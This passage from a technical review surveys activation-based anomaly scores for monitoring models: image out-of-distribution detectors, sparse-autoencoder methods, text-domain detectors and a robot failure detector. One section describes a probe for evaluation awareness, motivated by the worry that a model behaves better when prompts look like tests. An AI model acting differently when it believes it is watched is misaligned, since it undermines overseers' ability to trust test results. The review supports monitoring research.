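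### Test prompts and real prompts

Operators approve models based on tests, so every deployment involves a shift from test prompts to real users' prompts. In *Probing Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025) investigated whether a model's activations distinguish the two. They were concerned that a model might behave better when a prompt looks like a test.

Researchers gave Llama 3.3 70B questions such as whether it was undergoing an evaluation, paired with the answers "yes" and "no", and recorded the activations at the answer. The probe is the average difference between the two sets of activations. To classify a new prompt, they measured the activations along this direction at each token and averaged the results. The probe reached an AUROC of 0.816 on a benchmark of test and deployment prompts.

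| Classifier | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Chosen probe | 0.816 |
| Probe trained only on the difference between "yes" and "no" | 0.682 |
| Number of special characters | 0.598 |
| Length of the prompt | 0.584 |
| Random direction | 0.517 |

Nguyen and colleagues conclude that the probe detects more than superficial patterns. Neither length nor special characters alone explain its score, but the team didn't test a classifier that combined such cues with word choice. When they looked at individual prompts, they found that those classed as tests often had more structure or formatting, and those classed as deployment were slightly shorter. The probe also gave test-like scores to some real users' maths questions, which resemble benchmark problems. It may therefore detect a style of writing that is common in benchmarks. The score of 0.816 is also somewhat inflated, because they used the same benchmark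 to choose the best of 80 layers.

This probe would make a poor alarm for the bank because, even if it worked perfectly, it would flag all real traffic, including queries the assistant handles well. It is more useful for checking how realistic the tests were. When Nguyen and colleagues applied it to four sets of safety tests for deception, it classed 100%, 94%, 81% and 37% of the prompts as test-like. An operator whose own test prompts scored very differently from live traffic would have reason to doubt the test results.

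### Features that cause the answer

Operators often care more about whether an answer is wrong than whether the input is unusual. *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (Huang, Tao and colleagues, 2025) predicts errors by checking whether a model computes the intermediate results it needs for a correct answer.

One of Huang and colleagues' tasks, PriceTag, asks whether an item's price lies between two bounds. The two intermediate results needed for a correct solution are whether the price is above the lower bound and whether it is below the upper one. They call such a description of the solution a high-level causal model, and they have to know it in advance.

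The next step is to find where the language model stores each intermediate result. Suppose a base prompt asks whether a $3 item costs between $5 and $10. The answer is no, because the price is below the lower bound. A source prompt asks about a $6 item and bounds of $2 and $8, where the price is above the lower bound. If we copy only "above the lower bound" from the source into the base, the answer to the base prompt should change to yes, since $3 is also below $10. This kind of swap is called an interchange intervention:

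r_new = (I − QᵀQ) r_base + QᵀQ r_source

Here r_base and r_source are the activations for the two prompts. QᵀQ picks out the part of an activation that lies along a small set of directions, and I − QᵀQ keeps the rest. A training procedure called distributed alignment search adjusts Q until the swaps change the answers as the causal model predicts. The directions in Q then carry that intermediate result in a way that affects the answer.

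To predict whether the model will answer a new prompt correctly, Huang and colleagues copy this part of the prompt's activation into several prompts that the model is known to answer correctly. They call this counterfactual simulation. The score is the fraction of these swaps that give the expected answer. A low score suggests that the model didn't compute the intermediate result properly for the new prompt, so its answer is more likely to be wrong. Unlike a correctness probe, the method needs no examples of wrong answers.

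They tested Llama 3 8B on five tasks and ten kinds of shift, such as typos, other languages and rephrased prompts. The shifts lowered the model's accuracy but didn't change the correct solution. The table shows AUROC for telling correct answers from wrong ones in three of the tasks. Where a method had several versions, the table shows the best one. In the name task, the model has to complete a sentence with the right one of two names.

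| Task and input | Output confidence | Probe on the last prompt token | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| PriceTag, usual format | 0.804 | 0.955 | 0.907 |
| PriceTag, different currency format | 0.631 | 0.627 | 0.856 |
| Name task, usual names | 0.935 | 0.822 | 0.999 |
| Name task, names from another language | 0.767 | 0.607 | 0.997 |
| Instruction following, usual prompts | 0.682 | 0.940 | 0.919 |
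| Instruction following, longer prompts | 0.931 | 0.830 | 0.860 |

The probe on PriceTag predicted correctness very well until the currency format changed, but then did little better than chance. It had probably learned patterns that correlated with correct answers only in the usual format. Huang and colleagues compared features across the model and found many that predicted correctness on ordinary inputs. Very few still did so after a shift, and those few coincided with the features that affected the answer. Counterfactual simulation did best on eight of the ten shifts, but output confidence beat it on longer instruction prompts.

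This is the best evidence in this section that an internal signal can still work after a shift, but the method requires knowing how the task should be solved. For PriceTag, the solution can be described in one line. For the MMLU exam, Huang and colleagues knew only how a model selects an answer option, and the advantage over other methods was small. Nobody has a causal model for answering a customer's question about a product that the bank's assistant has no instructions for. The method also runs the language model again for every swap, so ten swaps take about ten times as much computation as one answer.

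### Failure scores for robots

Robots face a similar problem when they get new instructions. A vision-language-action model controls a robot by turning camera images and a written instruction into movements. According to *SAFE* (2025), which proposes a failure detector for these models, they succeed on 80–90% of attempts at tasks they were trained on but only 30–60% at new ones. *SAFE* argues that a new task shouldn't count as a failure in itself, because a general-purpose robot will meet new tasks all the time and complete many of them. A monitor that measured only novelty would stop the robot too often.

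The SAFE detector is a small network of one or two layers that reads activations from the robot policy's final layer. It learns from successful and failed attempts at several tasks, with one outcome label per attempt. In the simpler version, the network gives each moment a value between 0 and 1. The running total is the failure score, which grows as more activations resemble those from failed attempts. An alarm then lets the robot stop, retrace its steps or ask for help. The detector adds less than a millisecond to each step.

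Across four simulated settings, this version reached an average AUROC of 0.814 on tasks from its training data and 0.780 on new tasks. The best distance-based alternative scored 0.813 and 0.739. That alternative compared the distance to stored successes with the distance to stored failures. Both methods therefore used labelled failures, and the comparison doesn't measure how well an ID-only score would do.

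SAFE's lead over the distance score on new tasks comes mostly from one of the four settings, a simulator called SimplerEnv, where SAFE scored 0.848 and the distance score 0.713. The tests in that simulator held out only one task as new for each of its two robots. In the other three settings, SAFE averaged 0.757 and the distance score 0.748. The policy's activations fairly clearly contain information about failure on new tasks, but it is less clear that a trained network extracts much more of it than the distance score does.

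The alarm threshold comes from successful attempts at familiar tasks. The limit on false alarms is guaranteed only if new attempts resemble those, and attempts at new tasks may not. The paper also tests only tasks in which a robot arm handles objects. It leaves open whether a detector trained on one type of robot, or in simulation, would work elsewhere.

### Novelty, difficulty, setting or error

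These signals track four different things, and an operator could mistake one for another because they often rise together. A question about an obscure product may be new, hard and likely to get a wrong answer, all at once. The differences show up on inputs where they come apart, as in these likely cases for the bank's assistant:

| Signal | What it tracks | Ordinary input that could raise it | Problem it could miss |
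|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown-name feature | Novelty, relative to pretraining | A customer's own name | A question about a celebrity |
| Top-k Energy | Difficulty, and also length | A long but routine complaint | A short, easy question about an unsupported service |
| Evaluation probe | Setting, and perhaps writing style | A neatly formatted list of transactions | An unsupported request in casual language |
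| Counterfactual simulation | Error, on a task with a known solution | A routine query that the model gets right in an unusual way | A wrong answer on a task that nobody has analysed |
| Failure detector like SAFE, trained on the assistant's past answers | Error, of kinds in its training data | A correct answer that resembles past failures | A new kind of mistake |

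## How is an anomaly score computed from activations, and how well does it work on images?

An anomaly score is a single number calculated from what a network computes for an input, and a monitor can compare it with a threshold. Researchers developed most of these scores on image classifiers. In a typical test, the classifier has learned the 1,000 classes of ImageNet-1K, a large collection of labelled photographs. The score must separate new photographs of those classes from images in other datasets. Image papers usually give AUROC as a percentage, so chance is 50, and their FPR95 is the share of anomalies that pass as normal.

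### Scores from the outputs

The simplest score is the highest softmax probability, with low values counting as anomalous. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) proposed it as a baseline. *Runtime Monitoring DNN-based Perception (via the Lens of Formal Methods)* (Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan, 2023) gives another example of the overconfidence seen in the cat-dog classifier. A classifier trained on handwritten digits assigned about 4,000 of 10,000 clothing pictures to a digit with a probability of at least 0.95. Dividing the class scores by 3 before the softmax made the probabilities less extreme, and a cutoff of 0.6 then filtered out much of the clothing. This division is called temperature scaling, and ODIN, the detector from the earlier FPR95 example, also uses it.

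Softmax also depends only on the differences between class scores. Scores of 10, 5 and 5 give a highest probability of 0.987, and so do scores of 5, 0 and 0, even though the second set is lower for every class. Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, proposed a score that keeps the overall level:

E(x) = −T · log Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

Here z_j is the score for class j, and T is a constant, usually 1. The energy is close to the negative of the largest class score, and equals −10.01 for the first set of scores and −5.01 for the second. Higher energy counts as more anomalous. Liu and colleagues argue that training lowers the energy of the images a classifier learns from, so unfamiliar images should have higher energy. In one of their examples, an ordinary photograph and a house number had softmax probabilities of 1.0 and 0.99, but energies of −11.19 and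 −7.11.

Across six unfamiliar datasets, energy lowered the average FPR95 from 51.0% to 33.0%. Average AUROC rose only from 90.9 to 91.9, and it fell on two of the datasets. The improvement also depends on the network. *Don't Replace, Complement* (Shin and Kim, 2026) compared 18 detectors on ImageNet classifiers. On ResNet-50, a convolutional network, energy had an FPR95 of 50.5%, compared with 57.1% for softmax. On ViT-B/16, a vision transformer, energy had an FPR95 of 88.5%, much worse than the 63.8% for softmax.

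### Distance from the reference activations

Distance scores use a hidden layer's activations instead of the model's outputs. Plain distance from the average reference activation does not account for normal activations varying more in some directions than in others.

Suppose a layer has two uncorrelated features with mean zero and variances of 4 and 0.25. The points (2, 0) and (0, 2) are the same Euclidean distance from the mean. Here, squared Mahalanobis distance divides each squared deviation by that feature's variance and adds the results, which gives 2²/4 = 1 for the first point and 2²/0.25 = 16 for the second. The second point scores higher because a value of 2 is four standard deviations from the mean on the second feature but one on the first.

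Mahalanobis distance also accounts for correlation. If both features have a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.9, they usually rise and fall together. The point (1.5, 1.5) has a squared distance of 2.4, while (1.5, −1.5) has one of 45. A monitor that checked each feature separately would flag neither point.

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, applied this to classifiers. They computed the average activation μ_c for each class c, and a single covariance matrix Σ for the deviations of all training images from their class averages. The score for a new activation f(x) is its squared distance to the nearest class:

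D(x) = min_c (f(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f(x) − μ_c)

A link to softmax motivates the shared covariance matrix. If the activations of each class follow a normal distribution and all classes have the same covariance, the class probabilities have exactly the form a softmax classifier computes. This makes the assumption plausible for a trained network but doesn't prove it.

Lee and colleagues tested the score on a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, with images of house numbers as the anomalies. At a threshold that accepted 95% of normal images, softmax detected 32% of the house numbers and Mahalanobis distance on the final features detected 55%. Combining the distances from all layers raised this to 91%, and slightly altering each image to bring it closer to its nearest class raised it to 96%. They weighted the layers with a logistic regression trained on both normal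 and anomalous validation samples, so that version isn't an ID-only score, although they report that tuning on normal images alone works about as well.

Nearest-neighbour distance makes no assumption about the shape of the data. The monitor stores the reference activations and scores a new activation by its distance to the k-th closest stored one. Suppose the reference values on a single feature are −5.2, −5, −4.8, 4.8, 5 and 5.2. A new value of 0 equals their average, so it would look normal if the score were distance from the average. But its nearest neighbour is 4.8 away, whereas each reference value has a neighbour within 0.2. The drawback is that the method needs much more storage. ImageNet-1K has 1.28 million training images, so storing 768 numbers for each would take almost a billion numbers, compared with 768,000 for the 1,000 class averages.

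Small details of the computation can matter more than the choice between these scores. A 2025 variant of Mahalanobis distance, MDS++, scales every activation to the same length before measuring distances. In Shin and Kim's tests on ResNet-50, this step raised the average AUROC from 66.6 to 87.0. On ViT-B/16 it made little difference, 87.9 compared with 87.2.

### Monitors based on neuron patterns

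Researchers in formal methods, the field that proves properties of software and hardware, developed a different kind of monitor in the same period. Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka (2018), in *Runtime Monitoring Neuron Activation Patterns*, recorded only whether each neuron in a layer was on (above zero) or off. They ran the training images through the trained network and stored the on-off patterns of the correctly classified ones by class. In use, the monitor raises an alarm if a new pattern differs from every stored pattern for the predicted class in more than γ positions. For example, the patterns 10110 and 10011 differ in two positions.

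The monitor was tested on a digit classifier that misclassified 1.19% of validation images. The last column of the table can be calculated from the other figures.

| Differences allowed (γ) | Images flagged | Flagged images that were misclassified | Share of all errors caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.66% | 10.7% | 69% |
| 1 | 2.01% | 21.9% | 37% |
| 2 | 0.60% | 31.7% | 16% |

Allowing more differences made each alarm more likely to indicate an error but left most errors undetected. The test also used ordinary digits, so it measured error detection, not shift detection. Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka suggest that frequent unseen patterns would indicate a shift in the data, which would be a stream alarm, but they didn't test this.

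The method guarantees that a correctly classified training image never triggers an alarm. The paper argues that this makes the monitor easier to certify for safety than a statistical score. But the guarantee doesn't extend to new images. On traffic signs, a monitor that allowed no differences flagged 33% of validation images, ten times the classifier's error rate.

Later monitors store more detail. *Provably-Robust Runtime Monitoring of Neuron Activation Patterns* (2020) records which of several intervals each neuron's value falls in, rather than only whether the neuron is on or off. *Customizable Reference Runtime Monitoring of Neural Networks using Resolution Boxes* (2021) records patterns from incorrect decisions as well as correct ones.

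In *Abstraction and Symbolic Execution of Deep Neural Networks with Bayesian Approximation of Hidden Features*, Berthier, Alshareef and colleagues (2021) analyzed features instead of single neurons because, they argued, single neurons have no clear meaning. They reduced each layer to a few features, divided each feature's values into intervals, and built tables of each interval's probability given the intervals in the previous layer. An input is an outlier if these tables give it zero probability. To detect a shift, an operator would build new tables from live inputs and compare them with the originals.

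### SAID and similarity to a class's usual features

SAID, the method in *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection*, combines distance scores with SAE features. Karmacharya and colleagues trained one SAE on each of four layers of an ImageNet classifier. They ran the training images through the SAEs and stored the average code (list of feature strengths) for each class at each layer. For a new image, SAID takes the class that the classifier predicts and compares the image's code with the average code for that class:

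S(x) = average over layers l of (z_l · μ_l) / (‖z_l‖ ‖μ_l‖)

Here z_l is the image's code at layer l, and μ_l is the average code of the predicted class. The fraction is their cosine similarity, which is 1 if the two codes have the same proportions and 0 if they have no active features in common. Images with low scores count as anomalous. If the average code is (4, 2, 0, 0), an image with the code (2, 1, 0, 0) scores 1, because cosine similarity ignores overall strength. An image with the code (1, 0, 2, 0) scores 0.4, because most of its activity is in a feature that is normally inactive for the class.

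Karmacharya and colleagues tested SAID on eight datasets with semantic shift. The table gives the averages. ViM, one of the alternatives, combines the class scores with a measure of how much of an activation lies outside the main directions of the reference data.

| Score | ViT-B/16 AUROC | ViT-B/16 FPR95 | ResNet-50 AUROC | ResNet-50 FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | 70.8 | 90.5% | 87.1 | 40.0% |
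| Mahalanobis | 89.4 | 35.2% | 74.0 | 57.8% |
| Nearest neighbour | 87.4 | 37.1% | 87.2 | 34.1% |
| ViM | 89.3 | 36.0% | 89.3 | 29.3% |
| SAID | 92.4 | 26.4% | 89.6 | 30.5% |

SAID clearly leads on ViT-B/16, but on ResNet-50 it leads by only 0.3 points in AUROC, and ViM has the better FPR95. The ranking of Energy and Mahalanobis distance reverses between the two networks, so an operator can't safely choose a score based on results from a different model.

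SAID's lead on ViT-B/16 also depends on the choice of datasets. Almost 90% of its AUROC advantage over Mahalanobis distance comes from four of the eight: close-up textures, handwritten digits, clothing, and medical images of COVID-19 patients. On the other four, which contain more ordinary photographs, the average advantage is 0.8 points.

Karmacharya and colleagues didn't include MDS++, which would have been a stronger baseline. Five of their eight datasets also appear in Shin and Kim's tests. On those five, SAID averages 88.9 on ViT-B/16, compared with 87.9 for MDS++. On ResNet-50, SAID averages 84.0, three points below MDS++. The results come from separate implementations, so the one-point difference means little, but they don't suggest that SAID is generally better than a well-tuned distance score.

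### Energy Profile Divergence

Oh, Shin and Kim (2026), in *Sparsity as a Key*, used an SAE to study what happens when a classifier mistakes an unfamiliar image for one of its classes. They trained the SAE on activations from a vision transformer, which splits an image into patches and processes them much as a language model processes tokens. The transformer also has one extra token that collects a summary of the whole image, and the SAE takes this token's final activation as input. It turns the activation's 768 numbers into strengths for 7,680 features and keeps the strongest 128.

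Each class had its own strongly active features, with almost no overlap between most classes. Unfamiliar images activated the features of the class they were mistaken for, but more weakly than real members of that class did. For example, some photographs from the nature collection iNaturalist were classified as plant pots, and these clearly activated the plant-pot features but barely activated the rosehip features. The classifier's mistakes are therefore systematic, since it assigns each image to the class whose features the image partly shares.

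Oh and colleagues also found that the total strength is spread more evenly across features in an unfamiliar image than in a real member of the class, where a few features hold most of it. Their score, Energy Profile Divergence (EPD), measures this difference. EPD is unrelated to the energy score computed from the outputs.

To compute it, they take the 15% of features with the highest average strength in the predicted class. They divide the image's strengths on these features by their total, which gives proportions P_i, and do the same for the class averages to get Q_i. The score is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much one set of proportions differs from another:

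EPD = Σ_i P_i · log(P_i / Q_i)

Suppose a class has three such features with average strengths of 6, 3 and 1, so that Q is (0.6, 0.3, 0.1). These are the scores for three invented images:

| Feature strengths | Proportions P | EPD |
|---|---|---|
| 5, 3, 2 | 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 | 0.05 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 0.24 |
| 3, 1.5, 0.5 | 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 | 0 |

The last image activates every feature at half the usual strength, but its score is zero because dividing by the total removes differences in overall strength. EPD therefore doesn't directly use the finding that unfamiliar images activate the features more weakly. It detects these images only if their profiles also have a different shape.

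On ViT-B/16, EPD had an average FPR95 of 41.0% across five datasets, the lowest of the 16 methods in the main comparison. The next best, a variant of Mahalanobis distance, had 43.4%. But Oh and colleagues chose the SAE's size and sparsity by comparing results on the same benchmark, which probably makes EPD look slightly better than it is. MDS++, which they ran separately, did better than EPD, with an average FPR95 of 39.5% and AUROC of 88.7, compared with 41.0% and 87.3. ViM also beat EPD on both measures when they replaced ImageNet with CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. The SAE helped explain the mistakes, but it didn't produce a better detector than rescaling the activations and measuring distance.

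Tests of the two SAE methods also gave conflicting results on how best to compare codes. Cosine similarity was the best measure overall in SAID's tests, but the worst of three in Oh and colleagues', with an FPR95 of 57.5%. This may be because SAID compares whole codes at four layers, while Oh and colleagues compared only the class's main features at the last layer.

### Which layers detect which shifts

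Middle layers are particularly helpful for detecting corrupted images, such as photographs with added blur or noise. Karmacharya and colleagues plotted the SAE codes of normal and corrupted photographs at several layers of ViT-B/16. The two groups largely overlapped in the final layer but were much easier to separate at layers 4 and 7, where the corrupted images also formed clusters by type of corruption.

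This is expected from how classifiers learn. A blurred photo of a dog and a sharp one have the same label, so training rewards the network for ignoring the blur by the time it outputs a label. Earlier layers still represent edges, grain and fine texture, which corruption changes directly.

The best layer for SAID varied with the dataset. Close-up textures and corrupted photographs were easier to detect in earlier layers. The final layer was best for NINCO, a set of photographs of unfamiliar classes, and for ImageNet-R, which shows familiar objects in forms such as drawings and sculptures. Using all four layers gave a higher AUROC than the final layer alone on every dataset.

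Much of this benefit comes from the added layers rather than the SAEs. When Karmacharya and colleagues added middle layers, nearest-neighbour distance improved even more than SAID did, with both SAE codes and raw activations, though SAID remained better overall. However, adding layers made a variant of Mahalanobis distance perform worse in some cases.

An operator who knows which shift to expect could give more weight to the layers that detect it. For example, a factory would favour early layers to detect a dirty camera lens and late layers to detect unfamiliar products. Karmacharya and colleagues recommend a plain average when the type of shift is unknown, because choosing better weights takes expert knowledge or examples of the shifted data. Favouring early layers can also cause false alarms, since they may respond to a slight blur that the classifier handles well.

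SAE features can also help someone investigate an alarm. Karmacharya and colleagues took 200 normal images and 200 from each kind of shift, and asked a vision-language model whether the names of the most active features fitted each image. The names fitted normal images more often than shifted ones, and the gap was larger in later layers. They caution that a mismatch in a late layer may result from a change that began in an earlier layer, so the layer with the largest gap isn't necessarily where the problem started.

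### Why near-OOD images are hard

All of these scores do badly on SSB-Hard, a dataset whose classes are not in ImageNet-1K but closely resemble classes that are. In SAID's tests, no method exceeded an AUROC of 72.6 on either network. SAID reached that figure on ViT-B/16 with an FPR95 of 83.8%, so it caught only about 16% of the unfamiliar images at a false-alarm rate of 5%. By comparison, its AUROC on handwritten digits was 98.6.

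Shin and Kim attribute this to the features that the images activate. Far-OOD images largely fail to activate the features of the class they are mistaken for, and a score can detect that absence. Near-OOD images activate those features about as much as real members of the class do.

Even two classes that the network knows can have almost the same SAE codes. Oh and colleagues compared the average codes of all ImageNet classes and found a cosine similarity of 0.94 between Eskimo dogs and Siberian huskies, compared with 0.03 between Shih-Tzus and passenger cars. If two known breeds of sled dog are that similar, an unfamiliar third breed would probably match one of them closely enough to go undetected.

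### Adding a signal to existing detectors

Shin and Kim's method, PLUS, adds a second score to an existing detector. This score measures how unusual an image is for its predicted class, using only the directions that matter most to that class.

They first train an SAE on the classifier's last hidden layer and find the 16 features that are most active in each class. The directions of those features define a 16-dimensional subspace for the class. For a new image, they compute its coordinates u within the subspace of its predicted class c, then the squared Mahalanobis distance from the class average:

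z(x) = (u − μ_c)ᵀ Σ_c⁻¹ (u − μ_c)

Unlike Lee and colleagues, they use a separate covariance matrix Σ_c for each class. Suppose a feature has a variance of 4 in one class and 0.25 in another of equal size. A shared matrix would use the average, about 2.1, so a deviation of 2 would score 1.9 in both classes. With separate matrices, it scores 1 in the first class and 16 in the second, where a deviation that large is much less likely.

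The small subspace makes this practical. A covariance matrix for all 768 dimensions of ViT-B/16 has 295,296 separate values, but one for 16 dimensions has only 136, few enough to estimate reasonably well from a few hundred images per class.

Finally, they rescale both scores using normal validation images, so that each has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and add them:

combined score = existing score + 0.5 · z

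An image that scores 1 on the existing detector and 3 on z would get a combined score of 2.5. The weight of 0.5 is the same for every detector and network, and the method needs no examples of anomalies.

Adding z raised the average near-OOD AUROC in all 126 combinations of 18 detectors and seven networks. The table shows five of the detectors on ViT-B/16, with near-OOD scores averaged over SSB-Hard and NINCO.

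| Existing detector | Near-OOD AUROC, before and after | Far-OOD AUROC, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Energy | 62.4 to 73.3 | 79.0 to 85.9 |
| Softmax | 73.5 to 78.1 | 86.0 to 88.4 |
| Nearest neighbour | 73.9 to 78.6 | 90.7 to 91.7 |
| Mahalanobis | 79.0 to 80.9 | 92.7 to 92.5 |
| MDS++ | 79.9 to 81.1 | 93.3 to 92.3 |

The weakest detectors improved the most, but an operator would have little reason to choose them. The strongest detectors gained one or two points on near-OOD data. Even with the added signal, the best AUROC on SSB-Hard was 75.0 with ViT-B/16 and 78.5 with ResNet-50.

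To test whether combining any two detectors would help as much, Shin and Kim added z to 714 already-combined pairs of existing detectors. Near-OOD AUROC rose every time, so z evidently contains information that the other scores lack, even if there isn't much of it.

That information doesn't depend strongly on the SAE. The choice of subspace does matter, because the near-OOD gain over MDS++ disappeared when Shin and Kim replaced the chosen directions with 16 random ones. But principal component analysis, a standard way to find the directions in which data varies most, did slightly better than the SAE on ViT-B/16 when they applied it to each class separately. It was also slightly better on Swin-T, another vision transformer, but 1.5 points worse on ResNet-50. Shin and Kim prefer the SAE because its results were more consistent across all seven networks, and they don't claim that its features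 have a meaning people could recognise.

The added signal also worsens detection of some far-OOD images, especially close-up textures. On ViT-B/16, nine of the 18 detectors got worse on textures, by up to 1.75 points. Adding z to MDS++ on that network slightly lowered the average AUROC across all five datasets, from 87.9 to 87.8. On ResNet-50 it raised the average from 87.0 to 88.6. With a detector as strong as MDS++ on a vision transformer, adding z is worthwhile mainly if an operator expects unfamiliar inputs that closely resemble the known classes.

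## How well do activation scores detect unusual text?

Activation scores detect a change of task almost perfectly, but most are poor at detecting unfamiliar requests on a familiar subject. Results on these harder cases depend heavily on the data a detector can use. Some detectors need only reference texts, others also need examples of anomalies, and one needs no texts at all to compute its score.

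### Distance scores and probes

Li, Wang and colleagues compared several detectors on Llama 2 7B. Mahalanobis distance reached an AUROC of 0.999 when the reference was SST-2, a set of sentences from film reviews, and the anomalies came from a different task. It reached only 0.671 when separating supported from unsupported intents in Banking77. A linear probe scored 1.000 and 0.958 on the same two tests.

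Li and colleagues gave the two methods different information. They fitted the Mahalanobis distance only on supported queries, at the model's final layer. They trained the probe on labelled examples of supported and unsupported queries, and used additional unsupported examples to choose the layer where the probe worked best.

According to the paper's list of test conditions, the unsupported examples for this split also came from Banking77. The 38 supported and 39 unsupported intents make up the whole dataset, so the training examples must have had the same intents as the test queries, even if the queries were different. A real bank would seldom have such examples, because it would need to know in advance which unsupported services customers would ask about.

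Most of the gap seems to come from these examples. The choice of layer explains little, since Mahalanobis distance reached only 0.70 on the same split when Li and colleagues applied it at the probe's layer in a separate test. But a simpler classifier trained on the same examples also reached only 0.70, so the examples alone weren't enough. That classifier used a single direction, from the average supported activation to the average unsupported one. The unsupported intents cover many topics, so one average probably describes them poorly. The full probe can weight every number in the activation separately.

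### Six boundaries

The separate test covered six boundaries between supported and unsupported text. Both scores in the table use the same layer, which Li and colleagues chose with the help of the probe's anomalies. RTE and MNLI contain pairs of sentences, and the task is to decide whether one follows from the other. CLINC150 contains requests to a virtual assistant.

| Reference data | Anomalies for training the probe | Test inputs | Probe AUROC | Mahalanobis AUROC |
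|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 film reviews | RTE sentence pairs | German–English translation data | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 20 Newsgroups (online discussion posts) | TREC factual questions | MNLI sentence pairs | 0.75 | 0.84 |
| CLINC150 travel requests | Related CLINC150 requests | CLINC150 banking requests | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| 38 Banking77 intents | Unsupported Banking77 queries | The other 39 intents | 0.45 | 0.70 |
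| The same 38 intents | 20 Newsgroups | 500 paraphrases of supported queries | 0.60 | 1.00 |
| SST-2 film reviews | RTE sentence pairs | More SST-2 film reviews | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Here the probe never beats Mahalanobis distance on AUROC. With newsgroup posts as the ordinary text, the probe was trained to recognise factual questions and then tested on sentence pairs, and its AUROC varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 0.19. Mahalanobis distance ranked the sentence pairs better, but at a threshold meant to flag about 5% of ordinary posts, it caught none of them, while the probe caught 40%. Some newsgroup posts are probably so unusual that the distance threshold ended up above the score of every sentence pair.

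The probe's 0.45 on Banking77, from the same test in which it caught only 4% of the unsupported queries, is hard to reconcile with the 0.958 in the detector comparison. A probe trained on the same 39 intents shouldn't do worse than chance on them, so the two tests may have used different training anomalies, contrary to the list of conditions. When Li and colleagues ran the probe on seven language models, its results on this split were again much weaker than on the first three boundaries in the table, so an operator shouldn't count on 0.958.

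For the paraphrases, a high AUROC means that the score raises alarms on supported questions. The last row compares two samples of the same data to check that neither score separates them.

Labels also helped in a comparison on six newer models, where the anomalies were unsafe requests. In *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection*, Chen, Kur and colleagues (2026) report AUROCs of 0.97 to 0.99 for a linear probe trained with unsafe examples, and 0.76 to 0.91 for Mahalanobis distance fitted on safe text alone. They also tested two methods that use only safe text, which group texts with similar SAE features and compare each new text with the nearest group. The better of the two beat Mahalanobis distance on every model, but by only 0.003 to 0.076 AUROC.

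A detector that can compute its score without example anomalies may still need some to choose which layer to use. *Unsupervised Layer-wise Score Aggregation for Textual OOD Detection* (2023) measured three scores at every layer of a text classifier and found that the final layer was rarely the best. The results at each layer also varied with the type of anomaly, so a layer chosen for one shift might work poorly for another.

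### Features that follow one another across layers

In *Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions*, Shaheen and Mendelson (2026) use all layers instead of choosing one, and they fit their score on reference texts alone. The score measures whether the SAE features active in neighbouring layers usually occur together. For example, reference texts about stolen cards might often activate a payment card feature in one layer and a theft feature in the next, so a new text with the same pair would look normal.

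They run each text through Google's Gemma 2 and apply a separate SAE at every layer. They average each feature's strength over all tokens, discard features that are common in text of any kind, and keep the ten strongest. This reduces each layer to a list of ten features out of about 16,000, with no record of their strengths. From the reference texts, they then estimate the probability of feature j in layer ℓ, given feature i in the layer before:

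p_ℓ(j | i) = (C_ℓ(i, j) + α) / (N_ℓ(i) + αD)

C_ℓ(i, j) is the number of reference texts with i in one layer's list and j in the next layer's. N_ℓ(i) is the sum of these counts over all j, and D is the number of features in the SAE. The constant α gives a small probability to pairs that never occurred in the reference texts.

A new text has ten features in each layer, so there are 100 pairs between two neighbouring layers. The anomaly score for those layers is

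a_ℓ(x) = −average of log p_ℓ(j | i) over the 100 pairs

and the text's overall score is the average of a_ℓ over the layers. Shaheen and Mendelson call this a Markov score because each layer's features depend only on the layer directly before.

Take an invented case with D = 10, α = 0.1 and one active feature per layer. The payment-card feature is active in nine reference texts. The theft feature follows it in eight of them and a travel feature in one:

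| Next feature | Count | Probability | Anomaly score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theft | 8 | 8.1/10 = 0.81 | 0.21 |
| Travel | 1 | 1.1/10 = 0.11 | 2.21 |
| One that never followed | 0 | 0.1/10 = 0.01 | 4.61 |

Using pairs of layers seems to help. In an earlier version of the score, which checked only for known combinations, single features gave an average AUROC of 0.845 and pairs gave 0.916. Chains of three layers gave 0.913, and two more complex sequence models did no better than the Markov score.

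It is less clear that the SAEs are necessary. When Shaheen and Mendelson replaced the SAE features with the 32 strongest values in the raw activations, AUROC fell from 0.912 to 0.753 with one of the complex models. But they kept only the positions of those values, which discards most of the information in the raw activations. The paper doesn't include a comparison with a distance score, which uses the size of every value.

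### Comparison with a likelihood ratio

The paper compares the Markov score with a likelihood ratio, a method that uses a model's outputs instead of its activations. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Your Finetuned Large Language Model is Already a Powerful Out-of-distribution Detector*, start with a pretrained model and a copy of it fine-tuned on the reference texts. The score divides the probability that each assigns to a new text:

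S(x) = p_pretrained(x) / p_fine-tuned(x)

Suppose the pretrained model gives a query about a lost card a probability of 10⁻⁴⁰ and the fine-tuned copy gives it 10⁻³⁰. The ratio of the first probability to the second is 10⁻¹⁰, so the query looks normal. If both models give a cooking recipe 10⁻⁴⁰, the ratio is 1 and the recipe looks unusual.

The ratio largely removes effects unrelated to the subject, such as text length. With newsgroup posts as the reference and film-review sentences as the anomalies, Zhang and colleagues obtained an AUROC of 1.000 with the ratio. The pretrained model's probability alone gave 0.008, ranking the texts in almost exactly the reverse order.

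The ratio works less well on short questions. Zhang and colleagues applied it to MetaMath, a model fine-tuned for mathematics, to separate maths problems from general reading questions. The AUROC was 0.21 when they computed the ratio on the question alone and 0.64 when they computed it on the model's answer instead. However, a service couldn't use the second version to reject requests before answering them.

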